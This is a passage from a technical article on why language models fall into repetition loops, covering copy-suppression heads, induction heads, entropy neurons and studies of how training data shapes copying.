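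The third explanation applies to models with tied embeddings, such as GPT-2 Small, which use the same matrix to read and predict tokens. If the residual stream contained only w_i, the vector for token i, the logit for token i coming next would be w_i · w_i. This is the squared length of the vector, and it is usually larger than the product with any other token's vector. By default, the model would therefore usually predict that the current token repeats, and negative heads could cancel that prediction.

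The strongest negative heads that McDougall and colleagues found were in GPT-2 Small and Stanford's GPT-2 models, which all have tied embeddings. But negative heads also appear in Pythia models, which use separate embedding and unembedding matrices. The fully trained GPT-2 Small also has little self-prediction left to cancel, since deleting the raw embedding after the first MLP improves the loss by only 0.003 nats. McDougall and colleagues suggest testing whether cancellation mattered earlier by checking whether tokens mostly attend to themselves in these heads early in training.

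All three explanations are consistent with L10H7's tendency not to suppress function words. There is little naive copying of these words to correct. Their unembedding vectors are also shorter than the average token's, which could make predictions of them less confident and makes their self-prediction weaker.

### Confidence with and without the head

The best evidence for the overconfidence explanation comes from measurements of GPT-2 Small's final predictions with and without each head's direct contribution. Most heads lower the entropy of the predictions, concentrating probability on fewer tokens. L10H7 raises it most clearly, and two other negative heads, L11H10 and L8H10, also raise it noticeably.

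McDougall and colleagues also measured calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the tokens it gives an 80% probability turn out to be correct 80% of the time. They scored the gap between the model's probabilities and the actual frequencies so that a perfectly calibrated model gets 0 and a model that is always certain gets 1. By this measure, L10H7 makes GPT-2 Small less overconfident, while most heads make it more overconfident.

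They also write that removing L10H7's direct effect changes the model from net overconfident to net underconfident. This contradicts the result above, because removing a head that reduces overconfidence should make the model more overconfident. They probably swapped the two terms. If so, GPT-2 Small is slightly underconfident with the head and overconfident without it.

Neither measurement can establish why the head formed. L10H7 usually suppresses one of the leading candidates, which tends to spread probability over the others. A head that formed to correct naive copying would therefore also raise entropy. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that the calibration results may be incidental. They also note that a head can form for one reason and later become useful for another. For example, L10H7 might have started suppressing related word forms only after it first formed.

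### Copying before suppression

To see what happens when these heads form, researchers need copies of a model saved early in training, called checkpoints. Pythia's developers saved 154 checkpoints for each model. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues used them in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) to follow models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters through 300 billion tokens of training.

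In most of the models, induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens of training. Copy-suppression heads emerged between about 2 and 8 billion tokens, as did the heads that copy names, though the speed and strength varied. These periods overlap, so the measurements don't establish which kind of head came first. In the 160-million-parameter model, some heads lost their function partway through training and other heads took it over.

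*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) examines this early period more closely. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". Early in training, Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters favor "John", the repeated name. The 160-million-parameter model is at its worst after 2,000 steps, or about 4.2 billion tokens, when it gives the correct name the higher logit on only 32% of prompts, compared with 50% for guessing. Its predictions of ordinary text keep improving during this period. Nine other training runs at this size, with different random seeds, data orders or starting weights, all showed a similar dip.

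Dahiya and Blondin traced part of the error to a set of heads that copy the repeated name. They replaced the output of these heads with its average over prompts in which no name was repeated. This raised the correct name's logit relative to the repeated name's by 0.80 in the 160-million-parameter model, and by 0.29 and 0.38 in the two larger models. In a second experiment, they replaced only the information that the heads received from the first mention of the repeated name with information from the other name. The heads' contribution shifted towards the other name, which is good evidence that they copy.

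At this stage, the head that later suppresses the repeated name most is almost inactive. In the 160-million-parameter model, it gives the second "John" 0.9% of its attention at the low point, 85% a thousand steps later, and 93% at the end of training.

Dahiya and Blondin then copied the finished head's weights into the early model and left everything else unchanged. The 160-million-parameter model now gave the correct name the higher logit on average, and the change closed 35% of the gap to the fully trained model's logit difference. In the two larger models, it closed 68% and 41% of the gap. The early models therefore already contained information that the finished head could use, and their logit differences were lower partly because they didn't yet have that head.

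Of the three explanations, naive copying fits this sequence best, since copying was causing errors before the suppressing head developed. Tied embeddings can't be the cause in Pythia. The overconfidence explanation fits poorly, because at the low point the smallest model gave the repeated name an average probability of 2.4%, far below the range where a higher probability brings diminishing returns. But McDougall and colleagues' test would use the texts on which the forming head helps most, where probabilities could be much higher.

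Dahiya and Blondin chose the suppressing heads for their effect on the name task and didn't apply the weight tests that McDougall and colleagues used for L10H7, so these heads may work differently from L10H7. The order of events also doesn't prove that copying caused suppression. Suppression may become useful only once there is copying to correct, but the training data could also produce this order for some other reason. Dahiya and Blondin suggest testing this by changing how copying develops during training and measuring the effect on suppression.

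Dahiya and Blondin found the same order in two of Stanford's GPT-2 models. After 1,500 training steps, information about the repetition was already making the models' answers worse, while the heads that would later suppress the repeated name had almost no effect. In OLMo-1B, a model from a third family, information at the second mention also changed from harmful to helpful during training, but they did not establish that the same mechanisms caused the change.

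### From GPT-2 Medium to Pythia-12B

McDougall and colleagues looked for similar heads in GPT-2 Medium by testing which heads attend to the token the model is predicting. Two stood out, and both were among the three heads that most strongly opposed the correct name in that model. The researchers also found weaker cases in Pythia models, which were trained without dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network during training), so dropout can't be necessary for such heads to form.

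Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) applied stricter tests to Pythia models in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*. They sampled 2,048 tokens and used each head's weights to check two conditions for each token. The first is that the token is among the five the head suppresses most when it attends to that token. The second is that the token is among the five the head attends to most when the model predicts that token. A head passed if at least half the tokens met the first condition and at least half met the second. One of the 384 heads in the 410-million-parameter model passed, as did two heads in the 12-billion-parameter model.

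Suppression also appears to be weaker in larger models. Gupta and colleagues took the two highest-scoring heads at each size and measured, in logits, how much those heads reduced the correct name's lead over the repeated name. The reduction was about 1.1 logits (25% of the final lead) at 410 million parameters and 0.2 logits (5%) at 12 billion. In GPT-2 XL, which has about 1.5 billion parameters, the heads they identified reduced the lead by 0.41 logits (9%).

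They propose that smaller models overshoot and then correct themselves. When they used the logit lens to read the prediction after each layer, the correct name's lead in the four smaller Pythia models rose above its final value and then fell. In the models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, the lead was largest at the output. They also followed four models through training and found that suppression broadly tracked the size of the overshoot. This would support a version of the naive-copying explanation in which larger models need less correction because they form the answer more accurately.

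But the two measurements aren't independent. If late heads subtract 1.1 logits from the correct name's lead, for whatever reason, the lead will tend to be higher before those heads than after them. Some of the overshoot is therefore the same suppression measured at an earlier layer. Gupta and colleagues note that they observed the training checkpoints without intervening in them, so the pattern is consistent with their explanation but doesn't establish it. The size of the overshoot also depends on how they read the intermediate layers.

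The decline with size could also result partly from counting two heads in every model. The number of heads that Gupta and colleagues identified as retrieving names grew from 98 at 410 million parameters to 389 at 12 billion. If larger models also spread suppression over more heads, each too weak to pass the tests, two heads would account for a smaller share of it. Adding up the effects of all heads that lower the predicted name's score would help show whether suppression is weaker in larger models or spread over more heads.

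These results come mainly from Pythia, a model family released in 2023. The newest model that Gupta and colleagues examined is Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024, so extending the trend to the much larger models of 2025 and 2026 would be a guess.

### Similar heads under other names

A head's effect on one task doesn't always show how it works. Tigges and colleagues report that copy-suppression heads in Pythia help with the name task by lowering the wrong name's score, whereas the heads that Gupta and colleagues measured lower the correct name's score. A copy-suppression head could lower either, because both names are in the context and earlier layers predict both. The disagreement probably comes partly from how the heads were chosen. For part of their analysis, Tigges and colleagues kept only heads whose removal hurt performance, while Gupta and colleagues chose theirs from the weights, whether or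 not they helped.

The same question arises when a model has to choose between a fact and a false statement in its prompt. Suppose the prompt claims that the capital of France is Rome and then asks for the capital, and a head makes "Paris" more likely. *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?* (2025), which tried to reproduce and reconcile three earlier papers, suggests that such heads work by general copy suppression rather than by favoring the truth. On that account, the head makes "Rome" less likely because the model is about to copy it, and would do the same if "Rome" were the right answer.

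Heads can also learn to lower the logits of earlier tokens when there are few candidates for the next token, a situation that has little to do with natural language. In an independent experiment, small attention-only models learned to predict sequences of 24 letters made from a block of six letters repeated four times. In a one-layer model with keys modified to make induction possible, two of the four heads copied the next letter. The other two attended to the last few letters and lowered their logits. Once the block is known, there are only six candidates, so ruling out three doubles the probability of each of the others. Ruling out three tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 would barely change the other probabilities unless the model had already assigned those three a high probability.

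These heads seem to select letters by position, so they don't perform copy suppression in the strict sense, which depends on what the model is predicting. They also make doubled letters harder to predict. On sequences such as "AABBCC", the model's loss was 86% higher than average, partly because the direct path between its input and output matrices had also learned to oppose an immediate repeat. A model with untied embeddings can therefore discourage repeated tokens without using a head.

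Some MLP neurons also suppress tokens. McDougall and colleagues cite 2023 studies by Steven Bills and others and by Elena Voita and others that found such neurons. A neuron can detect that a token occurred earlier only if an attention head has already brought that information to the current position. A neuron adds the same vector whenever it fires, so suppressing thousands of different names would take many neurons. L10H7 can suppress most of GPT-2 Small's vocabulary because it reads the token's identity from the position it attends to.

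## Why do the opposing heads fail to stop a loop?

In the sentences about John and Mary, GPT-2 Small's negative heads lower the logit of the name that other heads have copied, but the copied name remains the model's first choice. In a loop, the opposing heads may similarly work normally and still leave the repeated token as the first choice.

### How much suppression a loop can absorb

In the toy model of a single induction head, once a ten-token loop fills the context, the copied token has log-odds of 4.67, or a probability of 0.991. If a suppression head subtracts 2 logits from that token at every step, the log-odds fall to 2.67 and the probability to 0.935. A sampler at temperature 1 then leaves the loop after about 15 tokens on average instead of 108, which is under 2 cycles instead of 11. Greedy decoding still never leaves, because the copied token remains the most likely one.

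The same 2 logits matter much more at the start of a loop. The table shows a token that would have a probability of 0.1 without copying.

| Matching positions | Probability without suppression | Probability with 2 logits removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| Ten-token loop fills the context | 0.991 | 0.935 |

After one match, another token could easily have a probability above 0.08, and greedy decoding would then choose it, but after five matches greedy decoding can only choose the repeated token. To end the loop at that point, the head would have to lower the repeated token's logit by more than 4.67 if a single alternative held all the remaining probability, and by more than 6.28 if the best alternative held a fifth of it.

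The suppression heads probably remove less than two logits. In the toy model, removing the 1.1 logits that Gupta and colleagues measured for the strongest suppression heads in a small Pythia model gives an average loop of 37 tokens, and removing the 0.2 they measured in the largest gives 88. L10H7 also leaves many function words unsuppressed. If a head removed the full 2 logits but acted on only half the tokens in the cycle, the loop would last about 27 tokens.

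The table assumes the head removes the same amount in every row. The amount a real copy-suppression head removes depends on how strongly earlier layers predict the token, and that prediction is weakest after a single match. The head would therefore probably remove less than 2 logits in the first row, where suppression could help most.

### Suppression weakens its own trigger

Suppression heads in successive layers also achieve less together than the sum of what each could do alone. GPT-2 Small has a second strong copy-suppression head, L11H10, one layer after L10H7. If L10H7 lowers the prediction of "love", L11H10 receives a weaker prediction, attends less to the earlier "love", and suppresses the prediction less.

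If, for example, each head removed 30% of the prediction's remaining strength, two heads would remove 51%, not 60%, and five would remove 83%. More heads would weaken the prediction further but never reverse it.

McDougall and colleagues tested the interaction by hiding L10H7's output from later components while keeping its direct effect on the logits. L11H10 then received a prediction that appeared unsuppressed, so it should have suppressed the same token again. The loss rose about twice as much as when L11H10 could still read L10H7's real output. This suggests that L11H10's reaction accounts for up to half of L10H7's indirect effect on the loss. But that indirect effect is tiny, and the KL divergence hardly changed between the two versions, which surprised the researchers.

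A head's attention also limits how much it can suppress a token. Its attention weights add up to one, so more copies of the token can bring the head closer to its maximum effect but not beyond it. In Mahaut and Franzon's prompted loops, opposition grew with each cycle but did not stop the repetition. Their natural loops showed no significant opposition, so the heads may fail there because they hardly act.

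### Removing a copying head also changes its opponents

If suppression depends on copying, ablating the copying heads should make the suppression heads fall back as well. McDougall and colleagues measured this on the name task. They ablated the three main name movers in GPT-2 Small, the heads that copy the correct name, and recorded how much each later component contributed to that name's lead over the other name before and after. If x_c is component c's original contribution and y_c its contribution after the ablation, its share of the self-repair is

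(y_c − x_c) / Σ_i (y_i − x_i),

where the sum covers all the components that come after the name movers.

L10H7 and L11H10 together accounted for 39% of the self-repair. They still lowered the correct name's logit, but by less, because the name movers were no longer predicting that name. The substitution that had made L10H7 attend almost equally to the two names had the same effect on L11H10, whose attention to them differed by only 0.0006 on average.

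Backup heads provide another kind of self-repair. Normally they attend less to a name that the name movers are already copying. After the ablation, the backup heads attend to it more and start copying it themselves.

| Head | When name movers predict a name | Effect of attending to the name | After the name movers' ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative head | Attends to it more | Lowers its logit | Suppresses it less |
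| Backup head | Attends to it less | Raises its logit | Copies it more |

The measure counts a reduction in a negative head's opposition in the same way as an increase in a backup head's contribution. In a hypothetical example, a negative head whose contribution goes from −2 to −0.5 counts as the same amount of repair as a backup head whose contribution goes from 0 to 1.5, because both contributions rise by 1.5.

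McDougall and colleagues understand the backup heads less well. Removing the correct name's unembedding direction from the name movers' output barely affected most backup heads, so they must detect the copying through some other signal. The 39% figure comes from one task in one small model. In a Stanford-trained GPT-2 model, one head also opposed the correct name less after a similar ablation, but unlike L10H7, it normally attended equally to both names.

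Ablating a copying head in a loop therefore doesn't isolate its contribution. Suppose an induction head adds 3 to the repeated token's logit and the suppression heads subtract 1 in response. Ablating the induction head removes both effects, so the logit falls by only 2. If a backup head then adds 1, the logit falls by only 1, a third of what the induction head added. A loop that continues after its strongest copying heads are ablated may still have depended heavily on them. Mahaut and Franzon's readings of individual heads avoid this problem because they leave the network intact, but they can't establish what caused the loop.

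### When copying competes with a known fact

Prompts that contain a false statement can be used to measure how often suppression outweighs copying. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2 Small 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". Copying favors "Google", while what the model learned in training favors "Apple". GPT-2 Small ranked the copied answer above the factual one in 96% of cases.

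Heads L10H7 and L11H10 supplied about 70% of the total opposition to the copied answer. Both attended to "Google" and lowered its logit, without directly promoting "Apple". Ablating both reduced the share of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%, so at their normal strength these two heads changed the outcome in only about 3.5% of the prompts.

Ortu and colleagues then multiplied the attention that these two heads gave to the false answer by five, and the share of true answers rose to about 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, the same change to three heads raised it from 30% to about 50%. So suppression can outweigh copying if it is strong enough. But the multiplication comes after the softmax, so the attention weights no longer have to add up to one. A head that already gave "Google" more than a fifth of its attention would end up with a weight above one, which a softmax can't produce.

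*Tracing Facts or Just Copies?* repeated the experiment with other multipliers. In GPT-2 Small, doubling the attention produced true answers on 14% of the prompts, and multiplying it by ten produced them on 53%. Multiplying it by 100 produced them on less than 1%, because the model mostly gave neither the true answer nor the false one. When the prompt stated the truth instead of a falsehood, boosting the heads made the model less likely to repeat it. At ten times the normal attention, it gave the true answer less than 70% of the time, as we would expect if the heads suppress copying in general.

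What replaces the copied token depends on the rest of the network. In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the true answer was part of the subject, as in "Microsoft Office 2007". With attention multiplied by ten, the model gave the true answer on 71% of these prompts but on only 23% of the others. On 45% of the others, it gave neither the true answer nor the copied token. Lowering the repeated token's score in a loop would likewise help only if another token scored high enough to replace it. If every alternative is weak, as may happen when the model has no more facts to add, the repeated token could still score highest even after a large reduction.

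The exact wording matters too. In the same replication, GPT-2 Small gave the true answer on 10 of 10,000 prompts when both sentences used the frame "Many people know", and on 1,928 when only the first sentence did. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, replaced the second sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone? Answer:". This raised the share of true answers from 5% to 50% without changing the network, about the same gain as multiplying the attention by five had produced. A verbatim loop favors copying in the same way as the matching sentences, and it provides more copies to draw on.

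Ortu and colleagues meant to use only prompts that the model completed truthfully without the false statement, but Dotsinski and colleagues also found that GPT-2 Small did this for just 5,179 of the 10,000. The main findings still held for GPT-2 Small and Pythia-6.9B after stricter filtering. They held less well for Llama 3.1 8B, where disabling the strongest copying head or boosting the two strongest opposing heads raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. Suppression may be spread over more heads in that model, or the logit lens may fail to identify the important ones.

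### Avoiding a repeat without suppression

A model can also avoid repeating a word because its copying heads don't act in the first place. Boguraev, Yao and Mahowald (2026), in *France or Spain or Germany or France*, studied sentences where a repeat sounds redundant in one context and natural in another. Suppose Mary has two options: philosophy, which she could study in France or Spain, and mathematics, which she could study in Germany or France. Continuing "She will go to France or Spain or Germany or" with "France" then makes sense, but it doesn't after a sentence that merely lists the countries and mentions France twice.

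People completed such sentences with the repeated word 72% of the time in the first kind of context and 28% in the second. Twelve language models, ranging from 70 million to 7 billion parameters, mostly showed the same contrast, though it was weaker in most of those with under 400 million. The smallest model sometimes copied the most recent noun, producing "Germany or Germany".

Boguraev and colleagues used activation patching to show that each mention of a repeated word carries information about its context, so the network can distinguish France as a place to study philosophy from France as a place to study mathematics. They then examined nine important copying heads in Llama-2-7B. These heads attended strongly to the second "France" in the context that justified a repeat, but not in the plain list.

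They describe this as suppression of copying, but the copying heads' own attention could explain it without any opposing head. They didn't test for separate suppression heads, and their evidence about attention consists of averages, without ablations.

The attention was strongest when the last pair of countries appeared in the same order in both sentences. The order made little difference to people. If copying heads in a loop are equally sensitive to wording, an exact repeat would keep them active at every token, even if the meaning gives no reason to say the sentence again. The usual restraint on the copying heads themselves would then be missing, and the later heads would have to counteract copying at full strength.

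### Lower confidence, same first choice

Some neurons counteract the confidence that copying produces, but they don't oppose any particular token. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) examines entropy neurons, which sit in the last layer and have unusually large output weights. These neurons write almost entirely in directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero, so they have little direct effect on the logits. But they lengthen the residual stream vector, which the network rescales to a standard size before computing the logits. The rescaling shrinks everything else in the vector and so reduces the differences between logits, much as raising the temperature would.

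Stolfo and colleagues tested these neurons on repeated text by showing GPT-2 Small 100-token passages of web text, each twice in a row. The model's entropy fell sharply during the second showing. They then capped one entropy neuron's activation at its average from the first showing. Entropy fell by up to a further 70%, so the neuron had been keeping the model from becoming even more confident. The entropy was already low, so the absolute change was smaller than this percentage suggests.

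The neuron's activation depends on the induction heads. Making one of them, L5H1, attend only to the first token substantially reduced the neuron's activation. Doing the same to two more induction heads brought the activation close to its level during the first showing. Like copy suppression, this restraint weakens when the copying heads stop working.

Entropy neurons have little effect on which token ranks highest. Suppose they halved every logit difference in the toy model's established loop. With all other tokens treated as one alternative, the copied token's log-odds would fall from 4.67 to about 2.3. Sampling would then exit the loop after about 11 tokens, but greedy decoding would repeat it indefinitely.

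### Testing the explanation directly

No one appears to have published an experiment that changes copy-suppression heads during a long generated loop. In the closest work, Doan and colleagues report that silencing repetition neurons in the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B made its output less repetitive, but they didn't study the heads that oppose copying. The idea that these heads resist a loop too weakly to stop it is therefore an inference from short prompts, Mahaut and Franzon's readings of individual heads, and simple calculations.

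Researchers could directly test whether suppression heads oppose a loop in GPT-2 Small, which loops readily and whose main suppression heads, L10H7 and L11H10, have already been identified. They could let the model fall into loops under greedy decoding, then ablate both heads together after one, three or ten cycles, since ablating only one would let the other compensate. If the repeated token's logit rose, the heads had been opposing the loop, and if it stayed the same, they had not been acting on it.

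One could test whether stronger suppression can end a loop by multiplying the heads' attention by five at the same points, as Ortu and colleagues did. The toy model predicts that this would end the loop much more often after one cycle than after ten.

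## Does the tendency to loop come from the training text or from the network?

Induction heads and copy-suppression heads form during training, as a transformer learns to predict text. Human text contains plenty of legitimate repetition, so the tendency to loop might come from the text. But two networks can learn different things from the same text. Some researchers have changed what a model can learn from and measured how much it then repeats itself. Others have compared finished models trained on the same corpus.

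### Words that many other words lead to

Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, argue that language itself causes repetition. They start from a Markov chain, in which the next word depends only on the current one. If B_ij is the probability that word j follows word i, the inflow of word j is

inflow(j) = Σ_i B_ij.

Inflow differs from frequency because it weights every preceding word equally, however rare. "Devoid" and "reminiscent" are uncommon, but "of" nearly always follows them, so each adds almost 1 to the inflow of "of".

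Here is an invented language with five words.

| Current word | Next word, with its probability |
|---|---|
| the | cat (0.6), dog (0.4) |
| cat | saw (0.7), and (0.3) |
| dog | saw (0.5), and (0.5) |
| saw | the (1) |
| and | the (1) |

"The" has the highest inflow, 2. A chain that starts at "the" always returns to it three words later, and it does so through "cat saw" with probability 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. If each word were equally likely to be followed by any of the five words, every word would have an inflow of 1, and the same path would have a probability of 0.008.

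Greedy decoding repeats "the cat saw" forever, but it would loop in any chain with finitely many words, whatever their inflow. Inflow is therefore more useful for explaining why sampled text returns to the same words.

To measure repetition in such a chain, Fu and colleagues define the average repetition probability,

R = Σ_{k≥1} tr(B^{2k}) / (ζn)^k,

where n is the number of words in the vocabulary and ζn is the average number of words that can follow a given word. The trace, tr, adds up the probabilities of returning to each starting word after 2k steps, which is long enough to go around a k-word loop twice. Under greedy decoding, ζn is 1 and the sum can be infinite.

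R has a proven upper bound that rises with inflow, calculated over two steps of the chain. A higher bound allows more repetition but doesn't guarantee it.

The result applies to real language models only if each step's probabilities differ from those of a fixed chain by independent random amounts that average zero and have a variance below 1/n, where n is the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 10,000, roughly the size used in the paper, the standard deviation must be below 0.01. Self-reinforcement violates these conditions because it always raises the probability of a repeat, and can raise it from near zero to near one. The theorem also requires more than four possible next words on average, which excludes greedy decoding.

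Fu and colleagues tested the idea by merging high-inflow pairs, such as "involved in", into single tokens. In a language model trained on Wikipedia text, this reduced the share of repeated n-grams to 15.6%, compared with 19.5% for top-p sampling with p = 0.9. They tuned both methods so that the text was about as predictable as human writing. The improvement is modest, and in their example the model still wrote four nearly identical sentences about a battalion "involved in Operation Iraqi Freedom".

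### Training on more and less repetitive text

In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Huayang Li and colleagues tested the influence of the training text using five collections: Wikipedia articles, web pages, legal documents and two sets of scientific papers. They sorted the passages in each collection by the share of two-token sequences that were repeats, then divided them into six parts with equal numbers of words. They trained a GPT-2 model from scratch on each part and had it generate text by greedy decoding.

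Within each collection, the models that learned from more repetitive text also wrote more repetitive text. They amplified the repetition more than tenfold.

Sorting documents by how repetitive they are doesn't isolate repetition, because the most repetitive legal documents, for example, might also contain more lists and standard clauses. Models trained on different collections repeated themselves to different degrees even when the collections had the same share of repeats.

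Li and colleagues therefore trained on whole collections and controlled which words the model could attend to. Their method, repetition dropout, finds every two-token run that occurs more than once in a training passage. With a probability of 60%, it hides all occurrences of that run from the attention heads, choosing again for each layer. The model must still predict every word, but it often can't use the earlier copy. In a control condition, they hid the same number of randomly chosen tokens. Neither restriction applied when the models generated text.

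The table gives the share of repeated two-token runs in 128-token outputs under greedy decoding.

| Training text | Normal training | Random tokens hidden | Repeated tokens hidden | Human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 47.1% | 38.3% | 9.8% | 3.6% |
| Legal documents | 51.7% | 38.8% | 10.2% | 2.8% |
| Web pages | 74.0% | 63.4% | 25.2% | 4.5% |

Hiding repeated tokens helped far more than hiding random ones. It also worked in fine-tuning the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL on Wikipedia text, where the share fell from 54.3% to 11.4%. But it made the models worse at predicting human text. On Wikipedia, hiding repeated tokens raised perplexity from 21.98 to 28.26, while hiding random tokens raised it to 23.50.

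This is good evidence of a cause, because the models differed only in what their attention heads could use during training. It is less clear that the text is the cause, because the model still had to predict the repeated words and only lost the ability to look back at the earlier copies. Induction heads work by looking back at earlier copies, so the experiment interfered with learning to copy, as other training methods do more directly. Its results therefore fit equally well with the view that loops require a network that has learned to copy.

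Li and colleagues also examined why human text repeats itself. In 300 Wikipedia passages, nearly half of the repeated word pairs served a grammatical purpose. About a quarter concerned the topic, such as "H. gammarus" in an article about that lobster species, and another quarter were stock phrases such as "pair of". When they hid the earlier occurrence from a normally trained GPT-2, the probability of the repeat fell noticeably only for topic words. This suggests that the model relies on copying mainly for names and subject matter, which may be why L10H7 often doesn't suppress function words.

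### Do other explanations reduce to repetition in the data?

Li and colleagues claim that repetition in the training data underlies three other explanations of looping: high-inflow words, the training objective and self-reinforcement. They argue that remedies based on these explanations work because they penalize repeated words.

They tested this by applying two of the remedies only to repeated words, then to an equal number of randomly chosen words. The remedies were Fu and colleagues' merging of high-inflow pairs and ScaleGrad, which changes the training signal to favor words that haven't yet appeared in the passage. ScaleGrad's developers blame looping on the standard objective of maximizing the probability of the training text.

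| Method, trained on Wikipedia | Share of training words affected | Repeated two-token runs in output |
|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 0% | 47.1% |
| Merging all high-inflow pairs | 31.1% | 41.9% |
| Merging repeated high-inflow pairs | 8.1% | 43.6% |
| Merging random high-inflow pairs | 8.1% | 52.4% |
| ScaleGrad on all words | 100% | 12.5% |
| ScaleGrad on repeated words | 19.0% | 17.5% |
| ScaleGrad on random words | 19.0% | 23.0% |

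The evidence supports the claim well for inflow, but the effect is small. The full method reduced repetition by only about five percentage points. Merging only the repeated pairs gave two thirds of that reduction, while merging random pairs made the output more repetitive.

ScaleGrad supports the claim less well. Applying it to random words cut repetition by 24 points, compared with 30 points for repeated words. Targeting repetition helped, but most of the benefit came without it. (The random selection presumably included some repeated words, which would narrow the gap.)

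Li and colleagues argue that self-reinforcement is a by-product of learning from repetitive text. In their examples, models trained with repetition dropout sometimes repeated a phrase but didn't get stuck. If they are right, repetition in the data could explain why the network learned to copy, but self-reinforcement would still explain why a loop continues once it has begun.

### How repeated word pairs produce induction heads

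If training text causes looping by teaching a network to copy, then changing the repetition in the text should change the network's induction heads. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, tested this using two properties of repeated word pairs. Frequency is how often the first word of an earlier pair appears again, such as a second "Mrs" after "Mrs Dursley". Reliability is how often the same word then follows it, such as "Dursley" after the second "Mrs".

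They generated artificial text from the word-pair statistics of real web pages, while setting frequency and reliability to chosen values. They trained 60 small two-layer models on different combinations and tested each on a random sequence shown twice. The score was the average attention that the model's best head gave to the token it should copy. According to a curve fitted to the results, that score reaches one half when

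reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378).

If 10% of tokens repeat an earlier word, about 37% of those repeats must be followed by the same word as before. If only 1% of tokens are repeats, about 89% of them must be.

Reliability mattered more than frequency. Induction heads formed when frequency was 10% and reliability was 90%, but not when frequency was 90% and reliability was 10%, even though 9% of the tokens completed a repeated pair in both cases. This makes sense because a head that copies "Dursley" after every "Mrs" improves predictions only if "Dursley" is usually correct.

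Aoyama and colleagues also selected natural text with different amounts of repetition. The heads became stronger when more training passages contained a repeated pair, and they didn't form when only 30% did.

The number of training tokens needed before induction heads appeared also depended on the number and length of the passages the model processed at each step, but not on model size. In a further experiment with synthetic text, even very frequent and reliable repeats didn't produce induction heads, by the main test, if the underlying process chose each token independently of the one before.

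Aoyama and colleagues didn't measure loops in generated text, but their results suggest that loops can arise because reliable repeats in human writing teach the network to copy, and the network then copies its own output. On this account, the text and the network both contribute, at different stages of the same process.

### Repeated documents can weaken copying

A corpus can also contain the same document many times. Unlike repetition within a document, this can make a model worse at copying, as Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) found in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*.

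"Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data" (Hernandez et al., 2022) describes models trained on 100 billion tokens each. In one set of runs, 90% of the tokens were unique and the other 10% came from a smaller sample shown repeatedly. A model with 800 million parameters did worst when the sample was 0.1% of the data, shown 100 times. It then predicted new text only about as well as a model half its size.

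Repeating the sample fewer times, or many more times, did much less harm. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that a large sample shown a few times is too hard to memorize, while a tiny sample shown thousands of times takes little capacity to memorize. In between, the model can memorize the sample, but only by using much of its capacity. They use rough numbers to show why training might lead to this. Suppose memorization reduces the loss on the repeated tenth of the data to zero but raises it from 2.0 to 2.2 nats on everything else. The average loss is then 0.9 × 2.2 = 1.98 nats, slightly below 2.0.

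Repeated training data harmed copying more than general prediction. When 3% of the training tokens were repeats, at the most harmful frequency, the models predicted new text about as well as models at most 15% smaller. On a test that repeated the first paragraph of Harry Potter 11 times, they did only as well as models up to three times smaller. Their induction heads also became worse at attending to the token they should copy.

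In one comparison of two-layer models, the model trained on unique text gave the last part of "Dursley" a 92% probability at the name's second appearance, while the model trained on repeated data gave it 10%.

Most models predicted the Harry Potter paragraph better with every additional copy, which is another sign of self-reinforcement. This improvement disappeared in a two-layer model trained with half its data repeated at the most harmful frequency. Such a model might loop less, but Hernandez and colleagues didn't have their models generate text. A model that has memorized passages could also repeat itself for other reasons.

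Repetition within an article, such as a recurring name, trains the model to copy from the context, whereas duplicates of an article across the corpus train it to memorize the text. If duplicates were common enough to damage the attention heads that sustain loops, removing the duplicates could strengthen those heads.

### Different outcomes from the same corpus

If the training text alone determined the tendency to loop, networks trained on the same corpus should loop to a similar degree. Vera Zúñiga examined this by comparing 17 models under greedy decoding, with only the last two tokens as input. If a run reaches two line breaks in a row and the model's most likely next token is another line break, the model will produce line breaks forever. The line break is then called a fixed point. The fixed-point fraction is the share of the 96 random starts that end at a fixed point.

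Several of the models were trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text. Pythia-160M had a fixed-point fraction of 0.432, while GPT-Neo-125M, a transformer of similar size, had a fraction of 0.052. Two recurrent models of about this size, RWKV and Mamba, scored zero. The gap between Pythia and GPT-Neo persisted across sizes. Four Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters scored between 0.365 and 0.802, while three GPT-Neo models with up to 2.7 billion parameters never exceeded 0.052.

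Even so, the line break was the most common endpoint for all four Pythia models and the two larger GPT-Neo models. In Pythia a line break led to another line break, but in GPT-Neo it usually didn't. Vera Zúñiga suggests that the corpus determines where runs end up and something about the network determines whether they stay there.

But a model can score zero and still loop. With a context of only two tokens, every run must eventually enter a cycle of some length. A model that alternated forever between a line break and "The" would score zero, although its output would be a two-token loop. The fixed-point fraction therefore distinguishes one-token cycles from longer ones and can't measure how prone a model is to looping.

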